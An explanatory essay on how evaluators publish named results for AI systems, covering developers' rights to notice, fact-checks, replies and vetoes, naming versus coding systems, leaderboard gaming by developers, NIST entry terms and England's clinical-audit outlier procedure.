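# Publishing Named Evaluation Results for AI Systems, and the Rights of Those Named to Check Them

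## What a named result is and who has a stake in it

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions that the tester sets and describes. University groups, nonprofits, government institutes and AI developers run evaluations, and many publish their results. A published result is a *named result* if readers can identify the system or its developer from it, even if neither name is printed. For example, a result for "the most widely used assistant in French pharmacies" is a named result. In a *coded result*, the evaluator replaces the name with a label such as "Model A", so that readers can compare systems without knowing which is which.

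A named evaluation result is a public claim about a particular party, usually the company that built the system. This *named party* may lose customers over the result, and it may know things about the system that the evaluator missed. The *evaluator* is the person or body that runs the test and answers for the published result. The two therefore have a stake in how much the named party can see, correct, answer or prevent before the public reads the result. Hospitals and government departments have dealt with versions of this question for decades, but practice among AI evaluators is new and uneven. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems in *Audit Cards* and found that only five gave the public a way to send in corrections. Only three disclosed anything about how the evaluators came to do the work, their conflicts of interest or their contracts,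 and those three mostly described the contracts of people hired as a human baseline for the test.

### One result, from test to correction

An evaluator sends Larkspur, an invented assistant, 100 requests it should refuse, such as one for help forging an invoice. A second language model grades the answers and marks 17 as failures. The evaluator keeps a *transcript* of each exchange, the full record of what the system received and did.

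The 17% is an estimate of how often Larkspur would fail on other requests of the same kind, based on these 100. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guidance post from Canada's innovation ministry, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for a system that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The corresponding interval for Larkspur's failure rate is 11% to 26%, so these results don't show that a rival with 13 failures is safer. ISED asks evaluators to publish the interval, along with the system's version and settings, how much people checked the automated grader, and the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

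Before publishing, the evaluator decides whether to name Larkspur. If it decides to, it tells the developer that a result is coming, and the two agree on an *embargo*, a ban on disclosing the result before a set date. The developer can't check a percentage alone, so the evaluator also sends six of the 17 failed transcripts as evidence. It withholds the other eleven because they contain *held-out test items*, questions kept secret so that nobody can train a system on them.

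The developer now has two weeks for a *factual-accuracy check*, a time-limited chance to point out errors of fact in the draft, without power over its conclusions. It reports that the draft gives the wrong version number, and the evaluator checks and corrects it. It also complains that the test is unfair because hardly any customers ask for forged invoices. This complaint disputes what the result means, so the evaluator leaves the text unchanged and offers to print the complaint beside it, which is the developer's *right of reply*. Lastly, the developer asks for a *redaction*, the removal of specific information before publication, because one of the prompts defeats Larkspur's safeguards every time and printing it would let anyone use it. The evaluator agrees and marks where it made the cut.

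The result appears on the agreed date. Three months later, another evaluator borrows the whole test to repeat it and finds that the grader misgraded five answers. In each, Larkspur restated the request before declining it, and the grader counted the restatement as compliance. ISED warns of this weakness in automated graders that count refusals. None of the five answers was among the six transcripts that the developer saw. The failure rate falls to 12%, and the original evaluator publishes a dated correction that shows the old figure beside the new one. If the fault had spoiled all 100 items, the evaluator would have owed its readers a *retraction*, a public statement that nobody should rely on the result.

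The first report was flawed, even though the corrected 12% lies inside the interval that the evaluator printed with the 17%. That interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for a grader that errs in one direction. Meanwhile, newspapers have told their readers that Larkspur is less safe than its rival, which had 13 failures. The correction reverses that order, though the data never supported ranking the two systems.

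### How the evaluator gets access

Why Larkspur's developer had any say depends on how the evaluator got access to the system, which can happen in three ways.

An evaluator can test a public product as any customer could. The list of past evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks most of the work of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, as "Partnership", but it marks the early 2025 tests of two Chinese systems, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as "No company involvement". When an evaluator tests a product this way, the developer has no agreement with it about publication and so no claim on the text. The developer may still be able to obstruct the next test, because most products require an account and, as Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out, the company that owns the platform can restrict that account.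 *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists loss of access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe models, and cites calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish testing in good faith. Where a developer has released the system itself for download, as DeepSeek did, closing an account would not prevent further tests. But an evaluator without the developer's involvement sees only what customers see, and may never learn that a hidden setting explains its finding.

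The second route is a contract, in which the developer gives an evaluator access to something the public cannot get and attaches conditions. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a variant without the usual guardrails, along with the system's raw written reasoning. It disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Developers have leverage long before there is a draft, because they largely decide what outsiders assess, who tests, who pays and what is published, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which refers to the leading developers. For example, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports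 that several of the four organisations that OpenAI invited to assess its internal models in November 2026 must accept OpenAI's choice of the staff they may interview.

The hope of another contract also influences an evaluator after the current one has expired. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lose an assessor future access. This pressure is hard to observe because evaluators seldom disclose that they have softened their wording. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did disclose such an influence after they investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders again had shaped their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting.

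On the third route, the evaluator, or the authority that sends it, has a legal power to demand access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that these include the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the infrastructure that hosts it, and whatever access the developer's own employees have. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the draft partly because it would lower the risk of long legal battles over the Commission's powers. A developer on this route has no invitation to withdraw, so its leverage is that it can challenge the scope of the demand in court and may have a legal right to a hearing before the authority publishes.

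Some laws combine the routes. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, but each developer will hire its own auditor, so the auditor's client will be the company it audits.

### What the parties stand to lose

People who use AI systems, and companies that build them into products, want results while they can still act on them, but AI results go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use the evaluator tested, and would require a new assessment whenever the developer updates the system. On that view, a sound result that spends four months in review may reach readers after the system it describes has left the market.

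Developers have both good and bad reasons for caution. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) favour *embedded assessment*, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to that of its employees. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they concede that this puts intellectual property at greater risk than remote testing does, and that it may turn up improprieties that damage the developer's reputation or expose it to legal action. Developers also have an interest in fairness, because they don't want to answer to customers for five refusals that a grader misread. Yet Staufer and colleagues argue that companies under evaluation, in AI as in other fields, have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how evaluators report them. Legitimate secrets and embarrassing facts can also appear in the same sentence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that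 what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information readers need to judge a model's risk.

Evaluators depend on their credibility, and many also need access from AI companies. These needs conflict whenever a finding is bad. Money is only part of the conflict. METR, for example, declines payment for its evaluations but accepts access and free use of models from companies. Regulators need findings that will survive a challenge, and they may get more detail than the public. Kalkar and colleagues would give regulators the full record where a system needs corrective action, and give the public a formal statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Regulators may not read the full record, though. Experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that policymakers are short of time and technical background and tend to read evaluation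 reports at a high level, which makes an error in the headline figure more serious than one in a footnote.

Any procedure for publishing named results has to balance the risk of publishing something false about a named party against the risk of delaying or suppressing something true. Suppose an evaluator drafts 100 results a year, and ten contain a mistake big enough to change the headline. A two-week check that catches eight of them lets two false results through and delays 90 sound ones by two weeks. Extending the check to three months might catch a ninth, but it would delay the 90 sound results by about another ten weeks each, and by then some would describe systems that nobody can buy. How long the check should last therefore depends on how often drafts are wrong and whether a late warning can still prevent harm, so a fixed rule for every kind of test is hard to defend.

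A named party is also much more likely to catch mistakes that lower its score than mistakes that raise it. Larkspur's developer had good reason to look for refusals that the grader had marked as failures, but no reason to look for failures marked as refusals, which do more harm to anyone who relies on the product. Letting developers check drafts will therefore mainly reduce false accusations, and catching false reassurance requires a reader with no stake in a good score.

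### Notice, checking, reply and veto

The word "review" can cover four different rights. For example, OpenAI says it supports assessors in publishing more detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". A reader cannot tell from that phrase alone whether the company may report mistakes, remove passages or stop publication.

Notice is the weakest of the four. A developer that learns of a result a week before publication can prepare a statement, warn its customers or repair a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it. None of this makes the result more accurate, so notice alone should hardly change how much a reader trusts it. Notice of a forthcoming *test*, however, can lower that trust. Charnock and colleagues observe that a predictable schedule gives a developer time to curate its documents and influence how its staff behave.

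A developer's right to check facts should raise readers' trust in a result, within limits, because someone who knows the system well and has a motive to find mistakes has looked for them. But the check is only as good as the evidence behind it, as Larkspur's six transcripts showed, and it supports the result only if the evaluator was free to reject the developer's objections. Charnock and colleagues therefore pair a time-limited chance to identify factual errors with *editorial control* for the evaluator, meaning the final say over what the report concludes and whether it is published.

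A published reply leaves the finding unchanged and gives readers a second document to weigh against it. It suits disputes that checking a fact can't settle, such as whether forged invoices are a fair test. A reply can be pure public relations. It is most useful when it makes a claim that others can test and when the evaluator answers it. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to document their reasons for disputing a finding, a separate panel of evaluators to examine technical disagreements, and the record to show anything left unresolved.

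The right to block publication is different in kind because it affects results that readers never see. Anthropic, OpenAI and their invited evaluators were still arguing over it in October 2026, when, according to Reuters, the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. If one developer's systems received ten evaluations, five favourable and five not, and the developer blocked four of the unfavourable ones, the public would read six reports, five of them favourable. Every word in those reports might be accurate, but readers would get a badly wrong impression of the systems. An unlimited power to redact can mislead in the same way on a smaller scale, so Charnock and colleagues would restrict redactions to sensitive information and have the evaluator state whether they matter to its conclusions.

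Disclosure repairs some of the damage. METR's note about OpenAI's approval lets readers discount that one post as they see fit, but they cannot learn from it about any posts OpenAI did not approve. An exit clause, one of the options that Charnock and colleagues discuss, would reveal more. The developer could still block the findings, but the purpose and dates of the assessment would become public regardless. Charnock and colleagues recognize that adverse findings may therefore never reach the public. Still, a reader who knows that ten assessments took place and can find only six reports at least knows that four are missing.

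## Whether to name systems, code them or pool the results

An evaluator who has tested several systems can name them, code them or *pool* the results by merging them into one figure for the group. In May 2017, for example, researchers tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, and the programs got 6.2%, 9.9% and 12.1% of the faces wrong. A pooled report would give the average, 9.4%. A legislator could learn from it roughly how reliable such software is, but nobody could use it to pick a program. A coded report would list the three figures under A, B and C, so a buyer would learn that the worst program made almost twice as many errors as the best, but not which one to avoid. The researchers named the companies, reporting 6.2% for Microsoft, 9.9% for the Chinese company Megvii and 12.1% for IBM.

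Supporters of naming argue that it lets buyers choose the better system and gives the developers of the worse ones a reason to improve them. Opponents reply that readers make too much of small differences, that developers tune their systems to the test, and that companies expecting a bad result will refuse to take part. There is some evidence on each of these claims, but most of it is thin.

### What naming did in face analysis

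The three figures come from the test behind Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which compared accuracy by skin type and sex together. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection of faces and 86.2% of another, so the researchers assembled their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, in which 46.4% of the faces were darker-skinned and 44.6% were female. The programs made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. Burnell (2023) uses the case in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* to show how much a single score can hide. One classifier was right on 90% of faces overall but misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. An evaluator who names a system can therefore still mislead readers by pooling results across the people it was tested on.

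On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The names became public 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study. IBM updated its program in that time, and the study's lead author presented IBM's new results alongside the original findings. This sequence follows a custom in computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the vendor and gives it a fixed time to respond before telling the public.

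*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. It also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. In the table below, the gap is a program's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest. In August 2018 every program did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, Aug 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, Aug 2018 |
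|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

The improvement at the named companies is large, and the audit very probably contributed to it. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had run this test on their programs in 2017 and both may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Kairos had also responded publicly to the first study, so the study had some effect on it too. The named companies also received advance notice, heavy press coverage and a view of competitors' scores, and there was no comparison group that received only a coded report. IBM had new results ready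 when the names came out, so it must have started work because of the advance notice, although it presumably expected the names to follow.

Raji and Buolamwini think competition was a large part of why the named companies updated their systems, because once one company reacts, the others come under pressure to follow. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates within a day of each other, about six months after the warning. That timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but also with each company simply needing about six months to prepare its update.

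The companies could have tuned their programs to the test. The researchers did not release the photographs between the two rounds, but their paper described the collection well enough for IBM to rebuild it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its version, whereas the follow-up audit found 16.97%. The rates appear to differ mainly because IBM counted only answers that its program gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Both rules are defensible, but a reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that someone was lying.

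### When nobody acts on a public report

Public results often get a much weaker response than this. National clinical audits in England compare hospital care with clinical standards and publish their findings, usually once a year. For *Exploring variation in the use of feedback from national clinical audits* (2020), Alvarado, McVey and colleagues interviewed 54 doctors, nurses, managers and other staff at five hospital organisations. Staff at all five said the public report drew little response outside the clinical service it covered. One paediatrician had never had a direct discussion with the hospital's board about the annual report on children's intensive care. A cardiologist's recommendations had changed nothing, and the cardiologist wondered why anyone collected the data.

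One reason was that the data were old. A report that came out in 2017 or 2018 might describe patients treated in 2015, and an information manager remarked that the hospital had changed its practice by the time the report appeared. Staff made far more use of figures from their own local databases, which they trusted and could get quickly. Alvarado and colleagues found that reputation and competition motivated some staff, but professional standards and financial incentives motivated most of the regular use.

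This evidence comes from interviews, and the researchers did not try to measure whether any change in practice worked. Still, the interviews suggest why *Gender Shades* got more of a reaction. Its results were less than a year old, and the companies it named sold to software developers who could switch to a rival. An evaluator can't count on either condition. Naming an AI system that its developer has already replaced is likely to have about as much effect as those late hospital reports did.

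### What a buyer can do with a code

A clinic that wants software to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, has many products to choose from. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 retinal images from 23,724 American veterans. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that an algorithm catches, ranged from 51% to 86% (HealthDay, 2021). In a statement quoted by HCPLive, Lee called it "alarming" that some algorithms in use somewhere in the world performed inconsistently. A clinic that learns only this range knows that the choice of product matters a great deal, but not which product to choose. If it already owns one of the seven, it can't tell how well that one performed.

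Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, looked for earlier large comparisons of several vendors' systems and found two, only one of which named the vendors alongside their results. Their own trial, published in 2025, also named the vendors. It covered 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London, and no vendor had used any of the images for training. The tables label the eight systems A to H, and a list near the front of the article matches each letter to a product.

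With that list, a clinic can see how each of the eight systems performs, which an average would hide. Sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. The lowest figure is just below the English screening programme's standard for human graders, which is more than 85%. The systems differed far more in how often they raised a false alarm for patients with no visible disease, from 4.3% to 61.4%. A system near the top of that range would send most healthy patients' images to a human grader, which is the work the clinic wanted to save.

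This trial also supports the fear that companies will stay away. The researchers invited 25 vendors, wrote to them twice and gave them 15 months to submit, and eight took part. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health, which had both supplied algorithms for the American study, were among the 17 that did not. A vendor may have stayed out because it lacked the European certification that the trial required, or because it had no plans to sell in England, so a product's absence doesn't show that it is bad. But if vendors have some idea how good their products are, the eight that entered are probably better than the market as a whole. Rudnicka and colleagues dealt with this by printing the names of all 25, so readers can at least see who is missing.

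Other named tests attract plenty of entrants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs continuing tests of face-recognition software and publishes the results by developer. By December 2019 it had studied nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers for differences in accuracy between demographic groups, according to NIST. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* report of March 2020 added five new developers and seven returning ones. NIST designs these tests to help US government and law-enforcement agencies decide where to use the technology, so a developer that stays away may lose sales. That probably explains more of the turnout than any wish to be named. The share of all developers that took part is unknown, because NIST has no list of those that considered entering and decided against it.

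The case for naming is stronger when a test is meant to guide a purchase. Pooling suits questions about a whole class of products, such as whether any screening software is ready for use without human graders. Coding is most useful early on, while the evaluator is still finding out whether the test works. If Larkspur's evaluator had published its first round under codes, the faulty grader would not have embarrassed anyone, and the evaluator could have published the names once someone had repeated the test. Using codes during grading also stops graders from favouring a brand, and the evaluator can still reveal the names afterwards.

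### Small differences and tuned systems

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers use a statistical model of paired contests to turn the votes into a score for each model, and they publish the scores by name. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a place in this ranking means by entering the same model twice under different labels in March 2025, without telling the organisers that the two were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, and four other models ranked between them.

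Anyone who read that ranking by position would have thought one copy was five places better than the other. The ranking included margins of error, but readers of a ranked list tend to look at the order first. Such scores usually follow the chess rating scale, on which a 17-point lead means winning about 52 contests in 100. A buyer would hardly notice that difference, even if the lead were real. Publishers can avoid this problem by listing systems that the test can't separate as one group, in alphabetical order, and by calling a system worse only when the evidence supports it. Clinical audit has formal thresholds for that decision.

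Singh and colleagues also studied tuning by training versions of one model on different mixtures of data, with the share from Chatbot Arena ranging from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. A developer with enough Arena data could therefore climb the ranking without improving its product in general. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. They did not show that any company had trained on its share in order to climb. Withholding names would reduce the temptation but make the ranking useless to most readers. Keeping the test items secret addresses the problem more directly.

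### What a right to withdraw does to the results

Naming also gives developers a motive to suppress individual results, and many will do so if the rules allow it. Suppose the scores of 100 systems on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and developers withdraw every result below 70. The mean of the upper half of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations above the overall mean, so the published mean is about 70 + 0.8 × 5 = 74, while the 50 withdrawn results average about 66.

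All the published scores are correct. But a system that scored 72, which is better than most, now appears to be below average, so its developer has a reason to withdraw it too. If every system below 74 is withdrawn, only about 21 remain and the published mean rises to about 77. A reader would conclude that the products are uniformly strong.

Suppose instead that the evaluator publishes the names of the systems that withdrew. Readers who know that developers withdraw low scores will assume that a withdrawn system scored about 66, so withdrawing protects only systems that scored lower. This is unfair to a developer that withdrew for an innocent reason, so the evaluator should let it publish its explanation. The list also has to separate developers who withdrew after seeing a score from those who, like the 17 retinal vendors, never entered, because a developer that declines in advance can only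 guess how its system would score.

According to Singh and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's organisers let some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model under aliases and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In data from January to March 2025, the researchers traced 27 such versions to Meta, ten to Google and none to academic laboratories. Meta's versions were tested in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models. Academic groups may not have known that private testing was possible.

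Choosing the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck and the developer keeps the luckiest. The margins of error in the experiment with identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical entries will score about six points too high on average, and the best of 27 a little over 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so a developer who tests many will gain more than this, though part of the gain will be genuine. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

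The researchers also simulated the effect, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for its size, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Some gain is not in doubt, since the best of several noisy scores is on average higher than a single one. Meta's actual gain is unknown because the researchers never saw the scores of its private versions. They also had a stake in the matter, as several worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and the study grew out of their complaint to the organisers in November 2024 that one of those models appeared in too few contests. They disclosed all this in the paper. A month after the complaint, the organisers published a policy promising to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers reported that large differences continued.

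Singh and colleagues want the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time. They accept that developers have good reasons to test models privately before release. A developer could fairly object that customers gain little from the score of a prototype nobody will ever use, and that having to publish it would push developers to test in-house, where outsiders learn nothing. A milder rule would require the organisers to print the number of versions tried beside the published score. A reader who sees that a model is the best of 27 can then roughly correct for this by taking 20 points off its score.

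The organisers of a ranking can also remove models from it. Singh and colleagues found that organisers had, without notice, almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while the official list of retired models had 47 entries. Nearly two thirds of the 205 had openly available weights. A model's score in this kind of ranking depends on which opponents it meets, so retiring some models also affects the reliability of the others' scores. A rule against withdrawal should therefore apply to the evaluator as well as the developers.

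### Entry terms that rule out withdrawal

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which covers searching for a face in a database, does not allow anonymous entry. The developer agrees in writing that NIST will publish all the results with its organisation's name. It can withdraw without being mentioned in the final report only until NIST receives its software, which is before any score exists. It also gives up the right to bring claims over the test against NIST's staff and contractors. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and to use it only for the test, or to rerun the test if someone later finds an error.

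These terms are effective because the developer hands over a working copy of its software, so it can't end an unwelcome test by closing the tester's account.

The rules also limit how often a developer can try for a lucky score. NIST accepts one submission per developer every four months in most of its face tests. At that rate, trying 27 versions would take more than eight years, and each result would carry the developer's name. The public tables are still not a complete history, because the 2020 report on a related test listed only two algorithms per developer. But NIST applied that limit to everyone, so no developer could use it to hide a particular failure.

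One weakness is that a developer may submit a prototype that it does not sell. A police force that reads a good score beside a company's name can't assume that the company's commercial product would score the same, and has to ask which version NIST tested.

NIST has kept the ban on anonymous entry in newer programmes. Its *Agreement to Participate in Friction Ridge Image and Features Technology Evaluation Exemplar* (2025), which covers fingerprint searches, includes the ban and requires developers to wait 120 days between entries. In July 2026 NIST started a wider programme, AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Its first tasks come from quantum physics, genetics and public safety. NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard with each eligible model's name, its scores and their uncertainty, and NIST's *AITE Overview* promises to post the results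 of all submitted systems and identify the organisations that submitted them. However, NIST (2026) does not define "eligible". If NIST can declare a model ineligible after testing it, it could withhold that model's results despite the promise to post them all.

The programme is too new to show whether AI developers will accept these terms. It began with results from one model, and the overview's table of participants lists only "Example Model 1", an open-source system from autumn 2025. NIST's *FAQs* say that entry is voluntary and that readers should not expect the same performance on other tasks. The London researchers published a list of developers who declined an invitation, but NIST can't do this because developers come forward on their own. Readers could infer something from the leading developers' absence only if NIST had first invited them by name.

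## How clinical audit checks a result before naming a hospital

The national clinical audits of England and Wales name hospitals whose results are much worse than expected. Such a hospital is called an *outlier*, meaning its result lies further from the expected value than chance would usually explain. The Department of Health's *Detection and management of outliers* (2011) set out how an audit should check a result before publishing the hospital's name. The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), which commissions the audits, has since taken over the procedure. The current version is HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025), where NCAPOP stands for the National Clinical Audit and Patient Outcomes Programme.

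HQIP calls an outlier flag a starting point for investigation. Much of the procedure involves checking for explanations other than poor care, such as a coding mistake or unusually sick patients.

### How an audit flags a hospital

An audit team first chooses an indicator, a measure clearly related to the quality of care. The events it counts must be common enough to show a real difference, and the Department of Health also wanted audits to consider whether a hospital could manipulate the measure. The National Neonatal Audit Programme's *Outlier management policy* (2026) applies the full procedure to five measures. One is whether staff waited at least a minute before clamping the umbilical cord of a baby born before 34 weeks. For deaths, the programme looks for outliers only among regional networks of units, presumably because a single unit has too few deaths to judge.

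The team then sets a target, which can be an outside standard or the average of all hospitals. It also has to report how good the data are. A hospital could look safer than it is by leaving out patients who died, so the team compares the number of patients in the audit with the number who were eligible, taken from an outside source if possible.

Hospitals that treat sicker patients will have more deaths even if their care is excellent, so the team adjusts for age, sex, severity of disease and other illnesses. Suppose a hospital records 30 deaths among 500 patients, a rate of 6%, and the national rate is 4%. A statistical model predicts 24 deaths for patients as sick as these. The hospital had 30/24 = 1.25 times the predicted deaths, so its adjusted rate is 1.25 × 4%, or 5%. The Department of Health warned that no model accounts for every relevant difference between patients, so patient mix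 is always a possible explanation for a hospital's result. It also warned that adjusting for ethnicity or deprivation can hide unequal care. HQIP nevertheless lists both among the factors audits are likely to adjust for.

Finally, the team measures how many standard deviations the adjusted result lies from the target. A standard deviation is the typical distance by which chance moves a result. A result more than two standard deviations from the target is an *alert*, and one more than three away is an *alarm*. If every hospital performed exactly to target, about 95% of results would fall within two standard deviations and 99.8% within three. The limits are narrower for large hospitals because chance affects their rates less.

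In 2011, alerts and alarms went through the same procedure. HQIP now reserves the full procedure for alarms. For an alert in England, the audit notifies the hospital's lead clinician, and also the regulator if the measure concerns deaths.

### From alarm to publication

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Working days allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audit team | Rechecks its own data handling and analysis | 10 |
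| 2 | Audit's clinical lead | Tells the hospital's lead clinician and supplies all relevant data and analyses | 5 |
| 3 | Hospital's lead clinician | Replies in writing, with any data errors or justifiable explanations | 25 |
| 4 | Audit's clinical lead | Reviews the reply and confirms or drops the alarm | 20 |
| 5 | Audit team | Writes to the chief executive and medical director, and notifies the regulator | 5 |
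| 6 | Audit team | Names the hospital | On the report's publication date |

The first five steps take up to 65 working days, or 13 weeks. The auditors check their own work for mistakes before contacting the hospital, and they send it the evidence along with the finding against it.

HQIP invites explanations at step 3, but at step 4 the audit drops an alarm only if corrected data no longer show one. If a hospital explains a bad result but the numbers don't change, it will still be named, and readers can judge the explanation. The National Neonatal Audit Programme is stricter about data errors and clears a unit only if the error was outside the unit's control. It can also attach a note about exceptional circumstances, such as an equipment calibration failure. In both processes the audit judges the reply to its own finding, and neither includes an appeal to anyone else.

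At step 5, an English audit notifies the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, together with NHS England and HQIP. A Welsh audit notifies the Welsh Government and HQIP. In Wales, the chief executive must also confirm that the hospital will investigate and that someone independent will vouch for the investigation. If the chief executive doesn't answer a reminder within 15 working days, the audit reports this to the Welsh Government.

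Audits in England publish without waiting for the hospital's investigation. The audit prints the hospital's response as a footnote or addendum, adds later findings online, and records if the hospital never replied. The hospital therefore has a right of reply but can't delay the report by replying slowly. Under HQIP's rules, an audit may leave out hospitals' names only when it is running an outlier analysis for the first time and testing the method. It should name alarm-level hospitals in later years.

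### The embargo of October 2025

The October 2025 revision of the guidance puts all communication about a hospital's outlier status under embargo until the audit has published its report. The January 2024 version did not tell hospitals to keep a flag secret. According to HQIP's summary of the changes, each audit must write the embargo into its own policy and repeat it to hospitals whenever it notifies them of a flag. The embargo also covers any data a hospital receives before publication. It applies in full to audit cycles that began after October 2025, and HQIP asked audits already under way to adopt it where practicable.

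HQIP's guidance gives no reason for the embargo. The embargo may protect hospitals, because at step 2 an alarm can still turn out to be a data error, and a later correction might not undo the damage from a leak. It also stops a hospital from publicising its own account before readers can see the figures.

The embargo can harm patients, who may choose a hospital while its confirmed alarm is still secret. HQIP limits this harm in two ways. The regulator hears of a confirmed alarm before the public does and can act on it. The hospital can act too, because the embargo covers only outside communication, and the 2025 revision asks the chief executive's office to pass the letter to the right people within five working days. If an AI evaluator copied the embargo but had no regulator to tell, users would depend on the developer being willing to act.

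The hospital also has no say over when the embargo ends, because the audit sets the publication date. This is safer for the public than an embargo that lasts until both sides agree.

The other changes were smaller. HQIP dropped the requirement to telephone the lead clinician before writing to the chief executive, and it spelled out the procedure for Wales in more detail.

### Hospitals that send no data

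A hospital that expects a bad result might prefer to send no data. Since 2024, HQIP has reported any eligible hospital that sends no data as an outlier, at the same level as an alarm. There is no result to check, so the procedure starts at step 5, with the chief executive and the regulator. The published report states that the hospital did not submit data and includes it in a list of non-participants. A hospital that withholds data for only some measures gets an alarm-level flag for each missing measure but is not included in that list. If a hospital was never eligible, the audit publishes nothing about it.

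This removes most of the incentive to withhold a bad figure, though a hospital with very poor results might still prefer a flag for missing data. HQIP requires audits to make clear that such a flag is about participation and is not evidence of poor care. Gaps within submitted data need similar treatment. The National Neonatal Audit Programme excludes babies with missing outcomes from its analysis, but it publishes how many outcomes are missing and runs an outlier check on missing brain scans.

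An audit can do this because it has a list of eligible hospitals. An AI evaluator would need a similar list, such as the list of the 25 vendors invited to the London eye-screening trial.

### Thirty AI systems and 200 test items

Suppose an evaluator gives 30 AI systems the same 200 test items and expects an ordinary system to fail 10% of them. The standard deviation of the failure rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. The alert line is 10 + 2 × 2.12 = 14.2%, and the alarm line is 10 + 3 × 2.12 = 16.4%, so a system needs at least 29 failures for an alert and 33 for an alarm.

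Suppose that all 30 systems really do fail 10% of the time. On a bell curve, 2.3% of results lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and 0.13% lie more than three above. On average, then, about 0.7 of the 30 systems would be above the alert line by chance, and 0.04 would be above the alarm line. An evaluator that named every system above the alert line would wrongly accuse at least one in about half of its rounds. With the alarm line, this would happen about once in 25 rounds.

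The bell curve is only approximate for counts this small. An exact calculation gives 0.8 alerts and 0.09 alarms per round, or about one false alarm every 12 rounds. The Department of Health recommended methods designed for small samples in such cases.

The strict alarm line also misses bad systems. A system with a true failure rate of 15%, when 10% is expected, would cross it in about three rounds out of ten. With 800 items, the line would drop to 13.2%, and the same system would cross it more than nine times out of ten. But with 20,000 items, a system that failed 10.7% of the time would trigger an alarm, even though hardly any user would notice the difference. HQIP warns audits that large numbers of patients can cause this problem.

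With an expected rate of 10%, the alert line for the 100 requests that Larkspur received would be 16% and the alarm line 19%. Larkspur's original 17% would have been an alert, but its corrected 12% and its rival's 13% would not. An evaluator following HQIP's rules for England would have told the developer about the alert without having to name Larkspur as an outlier.

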